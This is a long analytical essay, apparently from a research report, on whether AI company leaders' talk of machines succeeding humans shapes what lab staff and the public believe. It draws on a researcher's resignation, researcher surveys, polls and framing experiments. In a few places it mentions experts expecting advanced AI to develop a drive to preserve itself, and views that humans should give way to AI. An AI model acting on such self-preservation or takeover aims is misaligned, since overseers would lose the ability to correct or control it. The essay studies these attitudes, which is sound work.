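An OpenAI employee who posts on X as viemccoy came closest to talking about succession. In a post that thezvi reprints, viemccoy imagined "a thousand beautiful futures" in which we share the galaxy with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences", but didn't explain who would make the decisions there. Viemccoy nevertheless supported pacing, and also wanted AI to eliminate death and disease, which suggests they didn't expect humans to step aside. An anonymous Google employee likewise hoped for tools that suit "our wants and AI's needs" and for a world in which their children are not wiped out. Both seem to care about AI systems for their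 own sake without wanting those systems to replace us.

We should expect comments like these from people who signed a statement about keeping AI under control. The comments show that many lab employees, including some at every large lab on the list, reject human disempowerment, but successionists had little reason to write anything.

### A resignation and two replies

Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the post had more than 115 million views by 9 September.

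Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Some critics think employees say such things to make their products look powerful and raise their companies' value. This is a weak objection to Coxon, who told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested.

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* gives in full the resigning Anthropic researcher's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, applies the remark about OpenAI to its "staff" and omits the word "many", which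 makes the remark sound more sweeping than it was.

The signature counts fit Coxon's comparison, since Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's. They don't show that Anthropic's leaders made its staff more worried. Coxon's own career is an example of the selection effect. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, which left OpenAI with one fewer worried employee and gave Anthropic one more. Anthropic then lost that employee when he resigned.

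Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) also quote him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

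Marks gave no figures, but his impression fits the large number of senior people who signed in July. Senior employees may see unreleased models and internal test results that others don't. They may also have joined when AI companies were small and attracted people who already worried about AI, or they may feel safer speaking up. If Marks is right, junior staff who take their cues from senior colleagues will mostly pick up fear, and successionist engineers will have trouble getting approval from above.

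Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and then "express fear privately". Jaron Lanier, by contrast, reported hearing AI researchers say at dinners and parties that humans should get out of the way. Each man was describing the people he knew, so both could be right. But Coxon's account is a reason not to assume that lab leaders who warn in public secretly look forward to being replaced.

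Hubinger and Marks also show that "accept" needs a third meaning. Besides expecting an outcome or approving of it, a person can knowingly take the risk that it will happen. Hubinger thinks there is a serious chance that his industry will kill everyone, and he still works in it. Similarly, someone who drives too fast accepts the risk of a crash without finding a crash acceptable, though the difference may not matter much to the other people on the road.

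Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his post, Coxon asked other researchers whether they should "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. He evidently thought that this claim of inevitability kept many of them working. The claim is about the race between companies, and a person can believe it while hating the idea of machine successors. A chief executive who says that someone else will build superintelligence anyway may therefore do more to keep employees working than one who calls AI our descendant.

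### What surveys and interviews found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has polled machine learning researchers several times. Nolan reports that in its 2022 survey, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

For their next survey, in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 70% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. Yet 55% of the 671 who answered a separate question thought that others' concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Many researchers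 evidently took the danger seriously but thought the public misunderstood it.

Three newer studies are relevant to what lab staff believe. Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger later interviewed researchers. A team at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey.

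The samples and questions in the table come from three papers: Field (2025); Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*; and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran the UCL survey.

| Study | Who answered | Response | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
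| Field and colleagues, interviews in August and September 2025 | 25 researchers, including 7 current and 4 former frontier lab staff | 14% of 182 people invited | Do you and your colleagues talk regularly about AI that automates AI research? "Are they worried? Excited?" |
| Field, survey published in 2025 | 111 experts, 16% of them in industry | About 10% of 1,090 | "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" |
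| O’Donovan and colleagues, survey in June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 77% of them at universities or research organisations | 7.6% of 99,516 started it | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |

Only the interviews focused on the people who build the most capable systems. Of the 25 researchers, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and six worried about people losing their jobs or their relevance. Every interviewee at a frontier lab said colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about these worries and "encourage us to think about them". Another said such discussions were "encouraged by the top", even among people who didn't believe in AGI.

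Academics described a very different atmosphere. A PhD student said that anyone who raised these ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". We would expect this difference between labs and universities if lab leaders had normalised the subject, and it is the most direct evidence that leaders influence what their employees consider normal. But they seem to have normalised talking about AI that improves itself, and often worrying about it. None of the quoted participants said that leaders encouraged them to welcome a successor.

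The interviews also support two other explanations. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, which is another example of selection. A former lab employee thought that people inside took rapid progress seriously because they had seen earlier objections to it turn out false. Employees may also speak kindly of their bosses to an interviewer, even one who promises anonymity.

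Field found that the opinions of the experts he surveyed formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think we could always switch off a badly behaved AI, and they wanted AGI sooner. People in the other cluster saw future AI as a possibly uncontrollable agent, which Field describes as more like a species than a tool. They expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more cautious about building it.

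So the experts who pictured AI as something like a species were the less willing ones. If a leader's talk of a "new digital species" led people to picture AI that way, it might well alarm them more. Field's survey can't show that it would, because people who already worried about AI may have sought out that way of thinking. The word "species" is also his summary and doesn't appear in the statements he asked people to rate.

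The researchers most concerned about AI welfare mostly weren't in a hurry to build AGI either. 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that we should care about. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale compared with 3.21 for people in industry, and most of them wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon". Sutton and Faggella both argue from the moral importance of machines towards letting them succeed us, but these researchers evidently don't go nearly that far.

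Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary Wired article about AI misuse. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Any increase in concern among those who read the warnings was slight, and Field couldn't distinguish it from chance. Only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so he could have missed a modest effect. Still, one persuasive essay apparently doesn't greatly change experts' views, and a chief executive's blog post probably wouldn't either.

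Few researchers in the UCL survey named loss of control as their single greatest worry about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered the question, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% named alignment and control, and 1.0% named disempowerment. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this a "clear corrective" to the media's interest in extinction.

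The survey shows that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry. But someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could still name misinformation as their biggest worry, perhaps because it is already happening. The survey also took place two years before "Pacing the Frontier", when models were far weaker. Karanam found that people in industry named existential risk about as often as people in universities did, but "industry" includes many firms that have never trained a frontier model.

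The same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), reports "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research". According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This could be because people make the best of what they think is coming, or just as easily because enthusiasts overestimate the chances of getting what they want. The question was about AGI arriving, and someone can welcome AGI while expecting humans to stay in charge of it.

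### The question that is missing

None of these studies included a question about whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans. O'Donovan and colleagues review several earlier surveys of AI researchers and don't mention one that did. The share of lab staff who hold successionist views is therefore unknown, and so is whether it has risen or fallen as their leaders have talked more about succession.

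Field's question about when to build AGI comes closest. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and the four possible answers ranged from never building it to developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. About 36% of the industry group, only five or six people, preferred rapid development. Those who wanted AGI soon also tended to see AI as a tool they could switch off, so their preference is weak evidence of whether they would hand anything over to it.

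A better survey would promise anonymity, ask separately about humans losing control and humans dying out, and ask employees to guess how their colleagues had answered, since they could overestimate or underestimate how many share a view. Some lab employees may well be successionists, since people from three frontier labs attended the gathering that Sigal Samuel described. Even if only 1% of employees held the view, a company the size of OpenAI would have about a hundred successionists.

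## What does the public accept, and does wording change it?

Most Americans think AI could escape human control, and most want their government to prevent it. The polls below asked what people expect from AI and what rules they would support. Some of the answers come close to showing whether people would find it acceptable for AI to replace humans, though none of the polls asked that question.

### What people expect

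YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in late October 2025, asking how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Of those polled, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity.

These answers make people look more certain than they were. Only 25% called the loss of control very likely, and only 20% said the same of destruction. YouGov also didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, though 13% chose it in the previous question, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity.

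Many people also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. While 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have thought both were likely. They may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "possible".

Although 53% of respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity, only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. So at least one in twenty thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't call that a mostly negative effect. Most likely, they weren't thinking very hard about the phrase "destroy humanity", which came up in a long online survey that also covered unrelated topics such as Halloween candy and the World Series. A convinced successionist could sincerely give both answers, but that explanation is much less likely.

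People who have worked in the technology industry seem about as worried as adults in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43% of them were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

The best evidence that people can expect something without wanting it comes from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, surveyed 2,000 American adults for it in autumn 2025. About half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", but only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

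### What people would support

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be worried about the pace (76% against 54%). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

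It is easy to support human control when you don't have to give anything up for it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about half of people also gave high priority to promoting innovation, but people rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between the two. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that even when Fox News made voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

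Pollsters have also asked about a specific proposed law. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sanders's Senate office, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan, and that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it.

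The bill was only days old, so most of these voters must have been reacting to the pollster's description of it. The plan also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who wanted the pause but not the ban had to accept or reject both. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Many of them might accept superhuman AI once scientists vouched for it.

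Still, these majorities don't seem resigned to machine successors. When the institute asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, the reasons with the most support were human extinction or enfeeblement and concentrated power. The institute wants those results, and it briefly explained the terms to participants first. But in its full report, people who knew more about AI were even more likely to find the risks a good reason to hold back, so ignorance doesn't explain the reluctance.

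### Would people merge with machines?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both proposed merging with machines, but polls suggest that most Americans dislike the idea. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 72% of Americans supported a global ban on developing robot-human hybrids, 71% supported one on AI-enhanced humans, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

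"Robot-human hybrid" probably makes people think of cyborgs, whereas Altman's merger could be as mild as a close friendship with a chatbot. But in YouGov's October 2025 poll, 78% also said it was unacceptable to form a deep emotional bond with an AI chatbot companion, and only 8% called it acceptable.

That question is also a useful model for polling people about AI replacing humans as the leading form of intelligence. It directly addresses what is acceptable, allows "not sure" as an answer, and begins with an instruction to answer regardless of what respondents have done themselves.

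People can believe a transhumanist's forecast without liking the outcome. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". But 59% agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", so at least a quarter of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A similar share, 64%, agreed that this use of AI would make it too difficult to say what is human.

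### How the question changes the answer

Two surveys from 2024 show how far support for a ban can depend on the question. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans in the AIMS survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% of 825 American adults agreed with a government ban on AI that has subjective experience, which is nearly the same thing as sentience, while 41% disagreed.

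The answer options probably account for some of the difference. Dreksler and colleagues gave people a neutral midpoint and an "I don't know" option. AIMS counts "somewhat agree" as support and excludes "no opinion" answers from its percentages. If, hypothetically, 20% of people had no opinion, 66% support among the rest would be only 53% of everyone. The word "sentient" may also remind people of films about hostile robots, while "subjective experience" sounds more academic.

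Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether developers should ever choose to build such systems. Among the public, 41% agreed that they never should and 31% disagreed. Only 17% of the 582 AI researchers surveyed agreed. The public was therefore considerably more cautious than the researchers, though the survey found no majority for prohibition. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The gap of 35 percentage points between two surveys in one year is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

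### Has opinion changed since 2023?

Repeating the same question is a safer way to track opinion than comparing different pollsters' results. The AIMS figures in the table below come from Pauketat and colleagues. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and the Future of Life Institute quotes a YouGov figure for the same fear in March 2025. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two Fox News polls about regulation, and Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated a question about jobs.

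| View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 | 66% in 2024 |
| Is concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in 2023 | 37% in March 2025 |
| Is confident that the US government can regulate AI properly | 39% in 2023 | 36% in 2026 |
| Thinks AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |

Fear about jobs rose the most, by 14 points in under a year. Fear of extinction fell between 2023 and early 2025, but YouGov's 2023 question came after two others about AI, which may have made respondents anxious. Support for banning sentient AI has risen steadily, though Pauketat and colleagues advise interpreting their trends with caution.

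Concern about the pace of AI can appear to have risen or fallen, depending on which polls are compared. In 2023, 49% of AIMS participants thought AI was developing too fast. By the start of June 2026, 65% of Americans said it was advancing too quickly and 1% too slowly, according to YouGov (2026). Some of that 16-point difference may be because 19% of AIMS participants were uncertain, and many of them might have picked "too fast" if pressed. Another pair of polls suggests a decline: 72% preferred to slow AI down in a different 2023 poll, and 66% agreed that it needed to slow down in an Ipsos survey from March 2026.

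There is no sign in these numbers so far that Americans are becoming fonder of the future some AI makers describe, in which people give way to machines. Pew Research Center found in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) that more Americans were using chatbots, but that views of AI and the speed of its progress leaned negative, even among younger adults. These findings don't refute Hans Moravec's forecast, though, since it only required people to keep buying the machines.

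### Alarm with little action

People can be alarmed about AI and still do nothing. In that Ipsos survey, which Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarises, 66% wanted AI's advance to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both statements. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* similarly describes the public as anxious about AI while seeing its expansion as "all but inevitable".

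This could be resignation, but a more ordinary explanation is job security. An office worker who thinks AI is moving too fast may still need to learn the software to keep her job, and she can do that while still voting for strict regulation.

Alarmed voters also have few obvious ways to act on their concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked Democrats who might run for president about Bernie Sanders's idea of halting the technology. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill against new data centres and declined to comment on Sanders's idea. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in three states.

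Anger about AI has turned into political opposition to data centres, but many opponents are angry about something else. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% cited water use as a major concern, another 18% cited energy, and only 14% said their top concern was a negative view of AI itself. A campaigner who wants to keep humans in charge can work with a neighbour who is worried about her electricity bill, but their alliance may end if the company offers to pay the bill.

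There are exceptions. William Lawrence, who wanted to pause both AI model development and data centre construction, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August 2026, partly by appealing to fears about data centres. On 5 October, people who wanted restrictions on AI held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety, though they were only "a small group", according to the caption of an Associated Press photograph.

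The polls therefore show alarm and broad support for rules that somebody else would have to write, but much less evidence that people are organising to get them. They don't show that the public accepts disempowerment. They also can't show what part lab leaders' talk has played in these responses, which experiments are better suited to test.

### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it. They edited published articles about large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and recommendation systems into two versions each, changing the wording but keeping the content the same. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred instead to "the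 mechanisms behind them".

The participants were Americans recruited between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 people. Of these, 366 had read a human-sounding version, 352 a plain version, and 97 a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts about severe risks from AI.

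To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers subtracted one change from another:

effect = (after − before, human-sounding version) − (after − before, plain version)

If worry about losing control rose by 0.3 points among people who read the human-sounding version and by 0.2 among the others, the wording would account for only 0.1. They then calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

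BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the effect is real as they are if there is no effect. A factor well below 1 is evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test can't provide.

The wording made no noticeable difference. With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. Lab leaders are usually talking about language models, and for those alone the result about losing control was inconclusive.

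After reading the Doomsday packet, people thought AI was worse for society (a Bayes factor of 147,324) and had less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). But even this packet produced no clear result on whether humans could lose control of AI. With only 97 readers, the study could easily have missed an effect. The researchers also asked different questions about control before and after the reading, always in the same order, so any difference in how alarming the questions sounded would have distorted the result.

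Readers of the Doomsday packet also seemed to describe a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor it reports is 2.671, slightly smaller than the 2.893 it calls weak a few lines later. One of the figures may be a misprint, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the finding until this is resolved.

Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's claims than to its style. If that is right, different kinds of succession talk should have different effects. Mustafa Suleyman's "new digital species" of 2024 was mostly style. Musk's forecast that humans won't be in charge in ten years is a claim, and is closer to the Doomsday packet. "Descendants" is somewhere in between, because it is a figure of speech that also contains a claim.

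The experiment also tested only mild wording. Saying that software "makes decisions" is so common that few readers would notice it, but a chief executive who calls software our offspring may shock them. Prolific's users also aren't typical. When the Sentience Institute gave the same survey to a Prolific sample and a more representative one in 2024, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group, and Prolific users saw less risk in AI. People who already use AI regularly may be less influenced by the choice of verb. Pauketat and colleagues couldn't explain most of the gap by age, politics or experience with AI, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

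### Do warnings crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from harm it is already doing, as critics often say, such as spreading misinformation and treating some groups unfairly. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

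Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence that warnings alarm people instead of numbing them, at least at first, and it comes from a much larger sample than the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet. It also suggests that worrying more about one subject doesn't make people worry less about others. But the headlines didn't present AI as humanity's child or describe a handover as good, and an endorsement of succession might affect people quite differently from a headline about disaster.

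### Beasts, viruses and species

None of these studies tested "species" or "descendant", and research on other metaphors is at best indirect evidence about those words. In the best-known example, published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, but the statistics were the same in both versions.

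People who read about crime described as a beast were more likely to want tougher policing, by a little under 20 percentage points in the first experiment. Those who read about it described as a virus were more likely to suggest dealing with causes such as poverty. The difference was larger than the one between Republicans and Democrats. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor. If a single word could change opinions on crime this much, calling AI our descendant might have a large effect on opinions about AI.

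Gerard Steen and two colleagues at Dutch universities ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, and didn't find the effect. They added a version with neither metaphor, which the original study lacked, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after they read the text. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whether the text described a beast, a virus or neither.

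Their result is also a reason for caution about the Doomsday packet. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from spending half an hour thinking about AI rather than from what the packet said. The change in views about society was so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and that the metaphors still had an influence once they accounted for this. They may be right, but an effect that depends on up-to-date opinion data and carefully matched texts is a weak basis for predicting how an AI company leader's remark affects the public. The metaphors also compared crime to a beast or a virus, and people have firm ideas about what to do with those. It is much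 less obvious what to do with a new species, which some people would want to protect and others to keep away. Among the AI experts Severin Field surveyed, those who saw AI as something like a species were more cautious.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write a short statement about the future of AI and vary one noun ("system", "species" or "descendant") and one verb ("could" or "will"). Changing the verb would test the effect of presenting the outcome as inevitable, which none of these studies tested. Participants would then say separately what they expect and what they would accept, and guess how other people answered.

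To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%, the study would need about 1,570 people for each version it compares. Testing all six combinations of noun and verb would take more than 9,000 people, over ten times as many as Hou and colleagues had. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 390 people per version.

### One reading against years of headlines

An experiment could exaggerate the effect of leaders' words. Hou and colleagues paid people to read carefully, tested them on what they had read, and immediately asked for their opinions. Outside the experiment, the same people might see only part of a headline. They would also hear opposing views, and hear from speakers they don't trust. The Sentience Institute found that only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits in 2023, so company leaders face a distrust that an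 unsigned article about AI doesn't.

But an experiment could also miss most of the effect. People tend to find a statement truer when they have heard it before, and one reading can't reproduce ten years of hearing that AI is the next step in evolution. Another problem, which the political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper pointed out in 2012, is that participants have often heard the argument before the experiment starts. Someone who has already heard Musk, Altman and a dozen podcasters call AI a species may be unmoved by one more article because what she heard earlier already changed her mind. If the experiment then found no effect, we would learn little about the effect of those ten years.

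It helps to work through some invented numbers. Say that one message moves a person's opinion by 1 point on a 100-point scale, that she hears one such message a month, and that a fraction *r* of any change survives from each month to the next. After many months, the total change settles at

1 / (1 − *r*)

If half of the change survives each month, the total never gets above 2 points, so years of talk hardly matter. If 90% survives, the total reaches 10 points. If 99% survives, it approaches 100, though she would presumably stop listening long before then. All three cases look the same in an experiment that measures opinion once, a few minutes after the reading. To tell them apart, researchers would have to contact the same people again weeks later, and preferably send some of them more messages in between.

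Researchers also can't make up for this by surveying people who already hear a lot of such talk, because those people choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard began, the typical audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. The typical AI researcher said 5% when asked a similar question in 2023.

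Better evidence may come from the Sentience Institute, which ran AIMS again in 2025 and is studying the effects of stories about AI (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

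## Do leaders shape opinion or respond to it?

Even a perfect experiment on how people react to succession talk would not show why leaders talk that way. Leaders may be selling something, or telling people what they already want to hear. Or leaders, staff and the public may all be reacting to the same news. In each case, talk and attitudes could change together without the talk causing the change in attitudes.

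### Fear as a sales pitch

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best case that frightening claims about AI are promotion. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", because companies worth so much need to be selling something extremely powerful. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it.

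The companies need the money. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that by October the company had made $750 billion in computing commitments and had to pay for some of that computing even if customers lost interest. Its initial public offering on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion. Trading opened 34% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

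Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have put investors off. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), published two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, quotes an S&P analyst who answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was "what you want" before a share sale, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves.

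Recruits may also like the idea of working on the most consequential technology in history, and they get shares. Dina (2026) says in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. Some people suspect that labs tell regulators AI is dangerous so that governments will let only a few large companies build it.

But promotion can explain promises of paradise as easily as warnings of extinction. Axios' *Shield your eyes* looked at AI leaders' utopian essays in 2025 and concluded that an industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars "may have no choice but to promise paradise". If both messages count as advertising, the theory can't predict which one a chief executive will choose. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. McNamee (2026), in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, infers that it does,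 while Serazio accepts that the risks may be real.

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the theory that fear of AI helps sell it. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete, he reasoned that if this were true, the people profiting most from AI should be spreading the fear, so he read what technology bosses had said. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm who said outright that AI might end humanity. Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also cites a book by Cade Metz that describes how Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

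This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against Serazio, whose argument is mainly about the labs. Amazon and Nvidia had profitable products to sell, while a lab that loses money has to rely on promises about the future. Lovely also observed that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had become more optimistic as their companies grew, which he attributed to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. But the leaders of both companies gave some of their starkest warnings in 2026, the year both companies prepared to sell shares, so this part of his argument now looks weaker.

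Some warnings came before there was any product. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This could not have been a sales pitch to customers, but it could have been one to future staff and donors. Altman would soon be recruiting researchers and asking rich people to fund a lab, and fear of what others might build was a good reason for them to join him.

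People who give up money to issue a warning are very probably sincere. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested at about the time Anthropic's staff could start selling. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Their sincerity doesn't prove that the chief executives who stayed are sincere too. The best evidence on the executives is second-hand. An employee at a leading lab told Lovely that he or she had discussed extinction risk privately with "basically everyone relevant", and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern".

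Anthropic's prospectus, published for investors on 26 October, is a poor test of either view, because the law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Its lawyers therefore had good reason to be thorough. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks. By Mills's count, the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity. The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to a pitch, because it describes Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

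Leaders' talk of machine successors could influence people even if it were all promotion, since promotion is meant to change what people do. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), says that an executive who predicts AI everywhere is "trying to get you to act in a way" that makes the prediction come true. A promotional motive explains why leaders speak, but a critic would need evidence about the audience to show that the talk has no effect.

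### Softer words about work

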